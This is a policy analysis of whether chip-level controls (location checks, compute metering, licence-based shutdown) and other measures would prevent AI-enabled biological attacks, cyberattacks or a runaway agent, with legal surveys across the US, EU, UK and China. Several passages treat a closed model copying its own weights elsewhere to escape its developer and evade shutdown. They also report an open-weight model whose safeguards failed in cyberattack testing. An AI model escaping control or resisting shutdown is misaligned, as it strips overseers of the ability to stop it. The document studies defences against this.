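Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is one of the schemes that only report. It uses server data and signal delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia announced on 30 November that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of the world's installed AI chips, which in January 2026 had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits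 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Even if each GPU covered were worth four H100s, the scheme would account for less than 3 percent of that computing power, and the total has grown since.

In their September assessment, CSET's researchers expected location checks to give inspectors useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thought the checks had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. They recommended that companies first try different methods, after which the Bureau of Industry and Security could require the best ones. A single body would track where each chip was supposed to be, even after several resales. If an incident happened before the trials ended, officials would choose a method without the evidence the trials were meant to provide.

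IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET called the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The two estimates are not directly comparable, since CSET's preferred system includes physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Some critics doubt that location tracking is practical at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that the Chip Security Act does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. The working prototype and Nvidia's own deployment suggest this objection is overstated for ordinary customers, but it may be about right for determined smugglers.

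A location check does not show what a chip is computing, which is a bigger problem for preventing another incident because officials could not use the check to find an attacker in a permitted location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites this limit when it defends the checks against privacy complaints.

Controls on use are much less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, but says versions with strong protection against tampering still need research. It cites a judgement that metering, in which a chip counts the operations it performs, has "low technological readiness", and reports no working prototypes. H100s already have counters that record operations and data traffic, and engineers could in principle add a maximum set by a licence. The difficult part is turning counters that owners use to improve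 performance into a control that owners cannot change.

A meter would be useful for enforcing a limit on training, because a large training run takes an enormous number of operations. It would be nearly useless against someone asking a model for dangerous advice. So would a limit on how many chips can work together, because it would have to allow groups of eight for ordinary servers to function.

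*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on verifying international agreements, describes checks that would let chips run existing models but not do large-scale training. If one of those models could do forbidden research, inspectors would also have to verify what people were using it for. The proposal assumes that inspectors have already located most AI chips and that the owners are cooperating, and neither assumption would hold for a criminal with one server.

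*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments make location checks stricter by requiring new chips to report their location securely before they will work. It also recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead, which would keep the hardware in a small number of large data centres. The second idea may be more valuable for preventing misuse, because a cloud company would be watching the account of any attacker who had to rent a server, and the chip would not need any new features.

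### How long the older chips would matter

Any feature that needs new hardware will be missing from the chips that people already own. Suppose that total computing power doubles every $D$ months, that every new chip has the feature from the day the law passes and that nobody retires an old chip. After $t$ months, the share of computing power without the feature is

$$s(t) = 2^{-t/D}.$$

With a doubling time of 10 months, the share of computing power without the feature falls to 12.5 percent after 30 months. Recent growth has been faster. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a doubling time likely between six and eight months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, which is a doubling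 time of about seven and a half months. At seven months, only about 5 percent of computing power would lack the feature after 30 months.

The older chips would still be there, and their share would shrink only because the total had grown. Whether this matters depends on what the government wants to prevent. A developer trying to build a frontier model has to keep up with competitors, so a fixed stock of old chips becomes less and less adequate. But running a particular open-weight model takes the same amount of memory in 2029 as in 2026. The computing power installed by January 2026 was equivalent to nearly 2 million servers of eight H100s, and one such server could run Kimi K2.

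The calculation also assumes that the feature is ready immediately. If it takes $L$ months to reach new chips, companies will keep installing chips without it, and by the time it arrives, the computing power without it will be $2^{L/D}$ times what it was when the law passed. The table gives results for two doubling times because growth could easily slow if data centres cannot get enough electricity.

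| Delay before new chips have the feature | Computing power without it by then, compared with when the law passed | Share without it four years after the law |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times (7-month doubling); 1.4 times (12-month) | 2%; 9% |
| 12 months | 3.3 times; 2 times | 3%; 13% |
| 24 months | 11 times; 4 times | 9%; 25% |
| 48 months | 116 times; 16 times | 100%; 100% |

Six months might be enough for a location check that runs on existing hardware. The Chip Security Act sets a 12-month deadline for basic tracking. Designing a chip and getting it into mass production commonly takes two or three years, so 24 months would be quick for a new control on chip use. The last row uses the slowest timetable that Rehman found in the Act for stronger mechanisms. Computing power will probably not grow 116-fold in four years, but even 16-fold growth would be a problem for anyone relying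 on those mechanisms.

Faster growth in the number of chips makes older chips a smaller share of the total sooner once the feature is available, but it also leaves many more chips without the feature in circulation if it arrives late. For a control on training, getting the feature into most new chips within a few years could be enough. For a control on misuse, every month of delay adds machines that can run a dangerous model without it.

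The outlook could be better or worse than the table suggests. Firmware updates could add location checks to some existing chips, although *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* says that many types already in use cannot be updated this way. Chips also wear out, and data centres replace them once newer ones are cheaper to run. But some owners will sell their old chips rather than scrap them, probably to smaller buyers who are harder to track. Every major company would also have to include the control in its chips. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's data, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, so a control that only Nvidia adopted would miss more than a third of the new supply.

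### Each response against each kind of incident

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each response would reduce the chance of a similar incident if the response worked as intended and, for the two chip controls, if the attacker's or agent's chips had the feature.

| Incident | Location checks | Limits on use in chips | Rules on developers | Checks on cloud customers | Defences at the target |
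|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, closed model | None | None | Large | None | Large |
| Biological attack, open-weight model | None | Very small | Medium before release; very small after | Small | Large |
| Cyberattack, closed model | None | Very small | Large | Very small | Medium |
| Cyberattack, open-weight model | Small; medium if the chips were smuggled | Small | Medium before release; very small after | Medium if the attacker rents chips | Medium |
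| Runaway agent, closed model | Very small | Medium, as a backup | Large | Very small | Medium |
| Runaway agent, open-weight model | Small | Large, if nearly all chips have them | Small after release | Medium | Medium |

For closed models, rules on developers work well in every row, because the developer can refuse requests, suspend accounts and shut down its servers. A chip control would mostly duplicate those powers, though it might still be a useful backup if the developer were slow, dishonest or no longer in control of its own systems. If a closed model copied its weights to machines elsewhere, its developer would lose most of these powers, and the incident would belong in the last row.

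The case for chip controls is strongest in that row. No company can recall the model, and the agent might move faster than officials could find out who owned each machine. If chips needed a fresh licence every day or so to keep working, officials could stop renewing the licences of every chip the agent might be using, without first finding the agent. But the same chips might be running a hospital's scheduling system or a bank's fraud checks, so officials would have to choose between stopping thousands of legitimate users and letting the agent continue. The agent could also keep running on any machines without the control, so the rating depends on nearly complete coverage.

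Location checks would be of limited use against a runaway agent. They could help officials list the data centres to contact, but most large data centres are easy to find anyway. Officials would mainly want to know which machines were running the agent, and location checks would not show that.

Checks on cloud customers are useful against attackers who rent servers, provided that the rules cover small rentals. Most proposals apply only to customers who use enough computing to train a large model, which is far more than one rented server provides. Lowering the threshold would bring in huge numbers of ordinary businesses and researchers. It might be cheaper to keep the threshold and have cloud companies respond quickly when a victim reports an attack.

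### Safeguards against a biological attack

The best evidence for the biological rows comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates assuming that language models had reached certain abilities and that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards.

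The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if models had abilities such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected models to do that only after 2030, but further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in 2025.

The researchers then asked about two safeguards: compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and keeping capable models closed and better protected against users who try to get around their restrictions. With both in place, the median expert's forecast fell to 0.4 percent, eliminating about nine-tenths of the increase that the experts had attributed to AI.

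Neither safeguard relies on controls in chips. The company that makes the DNA applies one, and the company that runs the model applies the other. The study does not estimate what a chip control would add, but if the experts are right, the two safeguards would leave little of the extra risk for it to remove.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is that they are opinions about an event with no good statistical record, and opinions can change. In the institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, which tested how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. The generalists predicted the results better than the experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. They also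 thought the chance of an outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from using a model, so they did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory skill.

The second is that one of the safeguards, keeping capable models closed, may no longer be available. It works only if every company that can build such models does it, and Moonshot has published the weights of models close to the frontier. That makes 0.4 percent look optimistic. It also makes DNA screening more important, because screening works regardless of which model the attacker used. A chip mandate could not make up for the loss of closed models, since running an open-weight model for a few evenings of questions takes so little hardware.

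### Removing dangerous knowledge from an open model

Developers usually try to make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests, but this did not work well for Kimi K3. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, American and British government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. But it never managed to run code of its choice in 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The most capable comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average, with the safeguards on the American closed models switched off.

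A developer could instead leave dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, out of the training data. This model-level measure could still have some effect after anyone can download the model, because users would have to get the missing information elsewhere. Training a model to refuse requests leaves that information in the model.

The effect on cyberattacks might be modest, however, because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. The approach may work better in biology, where an attacker depends more on facts about specific organisms. In either field, someone with the right data could teach the model some of what its developer had left out, and older models such as Kimi K3 would still be available.

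Legislators could require developers of new open-weight models to test them for dangerous knowledge and remove it before release. Any reduction in that knowledge would apply to every copy as released, including copies on chips without governance features. The requirement would not bind foreign companies that did not sell in the country.

### Why a poor fit may not stop a mandate

A government could mandate chip controls after an incident even if those controls would not have prevented it. Congress responded to the Oklahoma City bombing and the anthrax letters with measures that would probably not have stopped them. Similarly, the Nvidia scandal has helped a chip-tracking bill that had nothing to do with the alleged relationship.

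These examples are good evidence that a bill does not have to match the event that brings it attention, but weaker evidence that a bill can pass with no good justification. The Chip Security Act addresses a real problem. Faisal reports that at the Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. The scandal made senators pay attention, but smuggling gave them a reason to vote for the bill, and that reason would have been just as good without the scandal.

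Location checks could benefit from the same arrangement after an AI incident. If a critic at a hearing said the checks would not have stopped the attack, a supporter could agree and say they were worth having anyway. The technology is already in use and is cheap by the standards of federal regulation, so a senator would risk little by voting for it.

Limits on use have no such second justification. Their only purpose is to stop dangerous activity, so if witnesses testified that the attacker had used one server for a week, supporters would have little left to argue. The limits would also face much stronger opposition, from companies that do not want anyone else to be able to stop their machines. A poor fit between a proposal and the incident probably matters most when the proposal already has powerful opponents, because it gives them an argument that neutral legislators can understand. Proposals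 to require taggants in explosives had this problem after the Oklahoma City bombing.

A bad fit between the controls and the incident can also weaken a law after it passes. The March version of the Chip Security Act tells the Commerce Department to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", which leaves officials to decide which techniques to require. According to Transformer, industry groups asked in 2025 for a comprehensive review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, and they would presumably make the same case to the department. If officials could not explain how a stricter control would prevent another attack, they would find it easier to settle for audits.

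After a biological attack, supporters of chip controls might still back a mandate that would do nothing about biological threats, to get an early start on a control that could stop a runaway AI agent. But legislators who passed it might feel that they had dealt with the attack, even though privately funded laboratories could still order DNA from companies that do not screen orders.

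## Domestic and foreign systems: legal powers and political resistance

Nvidia could probably add location checks to many recent chips with a firmware update, but a government would need legal authority to require it. The US government has a lot of authority over exported chips but very little over chips used domestically. The president could put new conditions on chip exports within days if an attack looked foreign, but officials would probably have to wait for Congress to pass a law before they could require changes to chips in US data centres.

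### What an American president could do within weeks

The fastest tool is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Commerce also applies it to foreign-made products that depend on American technology, which matters because Nvidia has most of its AI chips made in Taiwan.

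Commerce can require a licence for a product by writing to the company that sells it, without first publishing a rule. In August 2022 it wrote to Nvidia to require licences, effective immediately, for sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China. In April 2025 it did the same for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Commerce can also attach conditions to licences, so it could require chips bound for Malaysia to respond to location checks. It would first have to require a licence for that destination if it did not already do so.

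Courts rarely interfere with these decisions, because the Act exempts them from most of the law that companies use to challenge federal agencies. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to temporarily remove a Chinese textile company from an export blacklist. The company could still argue that officials had plainly exceeded their powers, but that is very hard to show.

The Act does not cover a sale from one American company to another inside the United States. It can apply to a domestic developer that serves foreigners, as it did in June 2026 when Commerce demanded a licence for two of Anthropic's models. But the export regulations generally exempt software that anyone can download, so a published open-weight model would mostly be exempt.

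The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat." The threat must come largely from abroad, so a purely domestic one would not qualify. The president could use the act to ban dealings with a Chinese AI company the day after an attack.

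The Supreme Court narrowed this law in February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling does not affect ordinary trade bans, but it suggests that the justices would be sceptical if a president claimed that the same word let him dictate chip design.

Congress also barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "information or informational materials". Two federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company that distributed a foreign model's weights could argue that the weights are informational materials too. No court seems to have decided that question, and the government would have a stronger legal case if it banned payments to the developer.

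Commerce also has powers over foreign technology, mainly under IEEPA. It can prohibit American companies from buying or using information technology from suppliers linked to a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia. It used these powers in June 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to issue a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. The powers are well suited to restricting a Chinese chatbot but not an Nvidia chip, because Nvidia is American.

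The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law officials would most likely try to use on a domestic company. It lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, direct scarce materials and pay for new production. It also lets the government demand information. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the Biden administration was using the act to make AI developers share safety test results. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement a year later.

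Officials have since considered more aggressive uses of the Act. The Pentagon threatened to invoke it in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). In November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job over the spy scandal, Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the Act to pressure the board into rehiring him. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, citing the Washington Post, notes that the Act does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company. An official told the Washington Post that the government could still use it to push Nvidia into less profitable military work. The Pentagon denied that anyone had proposed this.

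In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. If he is right, a president might well use the Act after an AI disaster. The government could order chips with a secure shutdown function for its own data centres and require suppliers to fill that order first. But the Act does not clearly let it specify the design of chips that Nvidia sells to other customers.

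| Power | Chip sold abroad | Chip sold at home | Foreign model | Domestic developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Yes, through licences and their conditions | No | Only through the American chips it uses | When it gives foreigners access to a closed model |
| IEEPA | Yes, in a declared emergency | Doubtful | Yes, though weights may count as information | Only its dealings with foreigners |
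| Commerce's foreign-technology powers | No | Only if the supplier has links to a foreign adversary | Yes, if it comes from an adversary country | No |
| Defense Production Act | Indirectly, by redirecting supply | For the government's own orders | No | Demands for information, and perhaps priority orders |

A president could also try to use import restrictions to control chips used domestically, because most AI chips in American data centres are imported. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after an investigation by the Commerce Department. *Learning Resources* did not concern that law. The president might offer lower tariffs on chips that support location checks. This would be a strange use of a trade law, and companies would probably sue.

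Finally, the president has to want to use these powers. According to Reuters sources cited by The Jerusalem Post, Trump and Vice President JD Vance helped Huang get his job back because they had become convinced that only he was protecting open-weight models. Trump's administration also restricted the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. It could drop a chip requirement that rested only on licence conditions just as quickly.

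### The bump-stock ban

On 1 October 2017, a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel fired more than 1,000 rounds into the crowd at a music festival, killing 60 people. He had fitted some of his rifles with bump stocks, which use the gun's recoil to repeatedly bump the trigger against the shooter's finger, so that a semi-automatic rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun.

Members of Congress introduced bills to ban bump stocks, but none became law. The National Rifle Association instead asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to review the devices. The ATF had told manufacturers for years that most bump stocks were legal, but in December 2018 it declared that bump stocks were machine guns under a definition from 1934 and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in.

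Michael Cargill, a Texas gun-shop owner, surrendered two bump stocks and sued. The 1934 law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Garland v. Cargill* that a rifle with a bump stock does not meet this definition, because the trigger still resets and moves again for every shot.

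Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the majority but wrote separately that Congress could change the law. He thought a disaster can show that a law needs changing without altering what the law means. He added that Congress might already have acted if the ATF had kept its earlier view. Days after the ruling, and almost seven years after the shooting, Democrats tried to pass a ban in the Senate by unanimous consent, but a Republican senator blocked it.

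Officials who wanted controls in domestic chips could easily make the same mistake. Suppose that Commerce, under pressure after an incident, announced that the Defense Production Act let it require a shutdown function in every AI chip. Legislators would have an excuse to move on. If a court struck the rule down three years later, supporters would have to start again in Congress without the public anger that followed the incident. Courts have also become less willing to side with agencies since the bump-stock rule. Two weeks after *Cargill*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law.

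Agencies do sometimes win such cases. In 2022 the ATF required sellers of kits for home-made "ghost guns" to put serial numbers on the main parts and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld that rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), because the statute already covered weapons that buyers could readily convert into working guns. So a new rule can survive under an old law if the law's wording fits. Export law lets Commerce license exports, so location checks on exported chips fit its wording fairly well. No existing statute fits a control on domestic chips nearly as closely.

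### Powers in the European Union and China

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a model's risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and the Commission can evaluate the model before making a request.

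A recall would work well on an American company's closed model, because the developer's nationality doesn't matter as long as the company wants European customers. But a recall would not remove an open-weight model from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

The EU's AI Act does not regulate chips. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover hardware, and most of its requirements apply from December 2027, but its purpose is to keep intruders out of products. A manufacturer could argue that a switch controlled by a foreign government is the kind of weakness the law requires it to remove. European officials who wanted governance features in chips would probably need a new law, which usually takes years.

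China would need less new legislation than any Western government to mandate controls in AI chips. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, the national cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region during a serious security incident. Rules from 2023 let regulators suspend public generative AI services. The State Council's revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, includes AI safety incidents among the emergencies officials should prepare for. None of these measures requires controls in chips, but Beijing could informally press Huawei, which designs some of China's leading AI chips, to add one, and outsiders might not find out about the request.

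### Britain's search for a power to stop AI

The United Kingdom has had the most detailed debate about shutting down data centres. The debate is about the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes as extending direct cyber regulation to data centres and other digital suppliers. In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed an amendment that would let ministers take powers to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems in it, in an emergency. Eleven other members, including two Conservatives, backed the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early June.

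Data centres would have to install whatever equipment they needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Failing to do so would be a crime. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power, and a company could ask the High Court to cancel related enforcement action or award compensation.

The definitions leave large gaps. An emergency requires a "security or operational compromise" of a network or information system, so a biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help would not count. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A criminal privately running an open-weight model on a few rented servers would apparently fall outside the power, even while using it to attack hospitals. British ministers also could not give orders to a data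 centre in Texas.

Sobel's wording might let ministers specify a chip with a built-in off switch, since it refers only to necessary "technical infrastructure". Operators would presumably prefer to cut the power or disconnect the network, neither of which requires special chips.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net". It also argues that British companies should rely less on foreign technology. A shutdown power would not help them if a foreign supplier withdrew its service.

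The UK government has focused more on suppliers and models than on shutdowns. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September the government was considering ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) described late amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology companies. In October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced further measures.

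A week later, ministers tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment was meant to help the government establish how such incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece opposing the amendment, says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. If a British power company used a model, the model's developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier.

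This activity has apparently not produced a usable way to shut AI systems down. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in British regulation, along with stronger safeguards for irreversible releases such as open-weight models.

Ministers are worried about losing access to foreign AI. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow frontier AI. Reynolds said that losing access to the best models would be counterproductive, and that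 no country could solve the problem alone. This reasoning would apply even more strongly to a British chip mandate, because Nvidia could sell its chips elsewhere while demand exceeds supply.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden means of controlling chips would help hackers and hostile governments and damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip as an example of how such schemes fail. He also rejected a comparison with smartphones, whose owners can locate or erase them remotely, because those functions are optional and the owner controls them.

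Supporters of chip controls can accept most of Reber's argument and still want location checks. In these checks, a chip signs a random number, which gives nobody the means to stop it or read its data. An attacker who broke the system might learn roughly where some chips were, or make them seem to be somewhere else, but hospitals using the chips would keep running. The argument is much stronger against remote shutdown, because a single stolen key could disable thousands of machines.

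Nvidia has since weakened its argument about choice by planning to require foreign cloud customers to run Fleet Intelligence, which Faisal says can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia can still consistently oppose kill switches, but it would find it harder to argue that any compulsory tracking destroys its customers' trust.

The industry's other main objection is that foreign buyers will go elsewhere. In June 2026 three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that reliable checks would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report, adds that the companies acknowledged they would profit from a mandate. Their argument makes sense for countries to which Washington now hesitates to allow chip sales,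 but a Japanese company that can already buy as many chips as it can afford would gain nothing.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume H20 sales to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chips had backdoors. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips.

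Opponents of a mandate can point out that a bill was already giving Beijing a reason to distrust American chips, even though it had not passed. But China may also have been looking for an excuse, since it has wanted for years to replace foreign chips with its own, regardless of any talk of tracking. Beijing has continued to object to American policy in general. Chow reported that in July 2026 it denounced the planned export measures as a threat to global supply chains.

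Nvidia has less to lose in China than it did in 2025. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there last quarter. If those sales disappear too, the risk of offending Chinese buyers will no longer be a good reason for Nvidia to oppose tracking, and buyers in friendly countries will matter more.

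### Allied governments and cloud companies

Allies have already worried about American control of equipment they had bought. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine, European politicians and newspapers asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon said there was no kill switch, but the aircraft depend on American software updates and spare parts. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability as a reason to reconsider buying them. Allies would object much more strongly to a real kill switch in every data centre.

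Governments could share control of a chip if engineers designed it to stop only when, say, three of five governments signed the order. This would prevent any one government from shutting down the chips an ally's hospitals rely on, but it would also leave two governments unable to stop a runaway AI agent if the other three hesitated. The Clinton administration split the Clipper chip's keys between two agencies for a similar reason, but both agencies were American, so that arrangement would not reassure a foreign buyer.

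Cloud companies have fought much milder rules than a chip mandate. In January 2025 a senior Oracle executive wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world, would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. These companies would also worry about chips that need regular licences, because a fault in the licensing system could interrupt their customers' work.

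The length of the licence involves a trade-off. Suppose that each licence lasts $T$ hours, that expiry times are spread evenly and that chips renew only when a licence runs out. If officials stop issuing licences to halt an agent, the average chip keeps running for another

$$\frac{T}{2} \text{ hours}.$$

If the licensing system breaks down for $h$ hours, where $h$ is less than $T$, the share of chips that stop is

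$$\frac{h}{T}.$$

With one-day licences, chips would take 12 hours on average to stop after officials ended renewals, but a six-hour breakdown in the renewal system would stop a quarter of all chips. Extending licences to one week would reduce that share to less than 4 percent but increase the average wait for a deliberate shutdown to three and a half days. Chips could renew early to protect themselves against breakdowns, but they would then take longer to stop when officials wanted them to.

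### Civil liberties

Civil liberties groups have long opposed built-in government access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned against the Clipper chip in the 1990s, and both it and the American Civil Liberties Union supported Apple in the San Bernardino case. These groups would have good reason to oppose chips that recorded their own activity, since police could demand the records and learn what people had asked an AI system. They would also fear that officials would use a shutdown function against critics.

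Location checks are less open to objection, because data-centre chips mostly belong to large companies and knowing that a server is in Frankfurt reveals very little about the people using it. Rules on models could raise a harder constitutional problem. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software, and federal judges accepted that source code can be protected speech. The government relaxed the rules before the courts had settled the matter. Someone who wanted to publish a model's weights could make a similar argument, but judges might treat weights differently, because they are long lists of numbers that people cannot read as they read code.

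If courts protected the publication of model weights, legislators would have another reason to regulate chips, because a law that requires a function in a commercial processor does not restrict publication.

### Does it matter whether the system is foreign?

American law makes it easy to restrict exports in response to a foreign threat. This suggests that a harmful foreign system would lead to export-linked rules on chips, while a harmful American closed model would lead to rules on developers. The table compares this hypothesis with five recent episodes, the first of which was a commercial shock rather than a harmful incident.

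| Episode | System | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Release of DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Chinese, open-weight | Bans on government devices in several countries; US licence requirement for H20 chips in April |
| Anthropic's safeguards, June 2026 | American, closed | US export licence requirement for two models |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | American, closed | US bill to make developers keep a kill switch |
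| Medicare breach, as Australia saw it | Foreign, closed | Proposed rules on developers |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Unidentified, reportedly open-weight | No concrete measures against Chinese models by late September |

The evidence supports the second half of the hypothesis. Both times American officials dealt with an American closed model, they went to its developer. The Anthropic case also shows that an export-linked rule need not concern chips.

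The evidence that an AI shock leads governments to seek chip controls is mixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American politicians with R1, a model close to the best American ones and built using Nvidia chips. A House committee on China published a report in April 2025 that called for tighter chip controls, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May. But officials had been discussing limits on Nvidia's H20 chip before R1 came out, so R1 doesn't fully explain the push for tighter controls. Some governments also responded by banning use of the model, which they could announce in a day.

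Australia's case shows that a foreign AI system does not always lead people to consider chip controls. OpenAI is foreign to Australia, but it is based in an allied country and has an office that officials can send questions to. Australia also has no chip exports to restrict. The hypothesis therefore makes sense mainly for the United States, and mainly when the foreign system comes from a rival such as China.

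Even then, the first response would probably be to restrict chip sales, since the Commerce Department could do that by letter and Nvidia would not have to change its products. Location checks would become useful once officials wanted to know whether the restriction was working. American policy has followed this order since 2022. Washington limited sales, people smuggled chips, and legislators proposed tracking them. An attack that investigators traced to a Chinese model could speed up the move to tracking considerably. It would add much less support for limits on how the chips are used, because officials who believed that China should not have the chips at all would have little interest in regulating what China did with them.

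If a Chinese laboratory trained its model on Huawei processors and the attackers ran it on the same kind of hardware, new conditions on Nvidia's exports would affect neither group. American politicians might impose them anyway, but opponents could fairly argue that earlier restrictions had encouraged China to build its own chips.

An incident involving an American open-weight model would be the hardest for the government to respond to. The developer could not recall the model, export law generally exempts published software, and a ban on foreign technology would not apply. Congress could limit future releases, but the administration has been protective of open-weight models, and developers might challenge the law as a restriction on speech. A domestic chip mandate would avoid both objections, but it would require a new statute and do little to stop an attacker who needed only one server.
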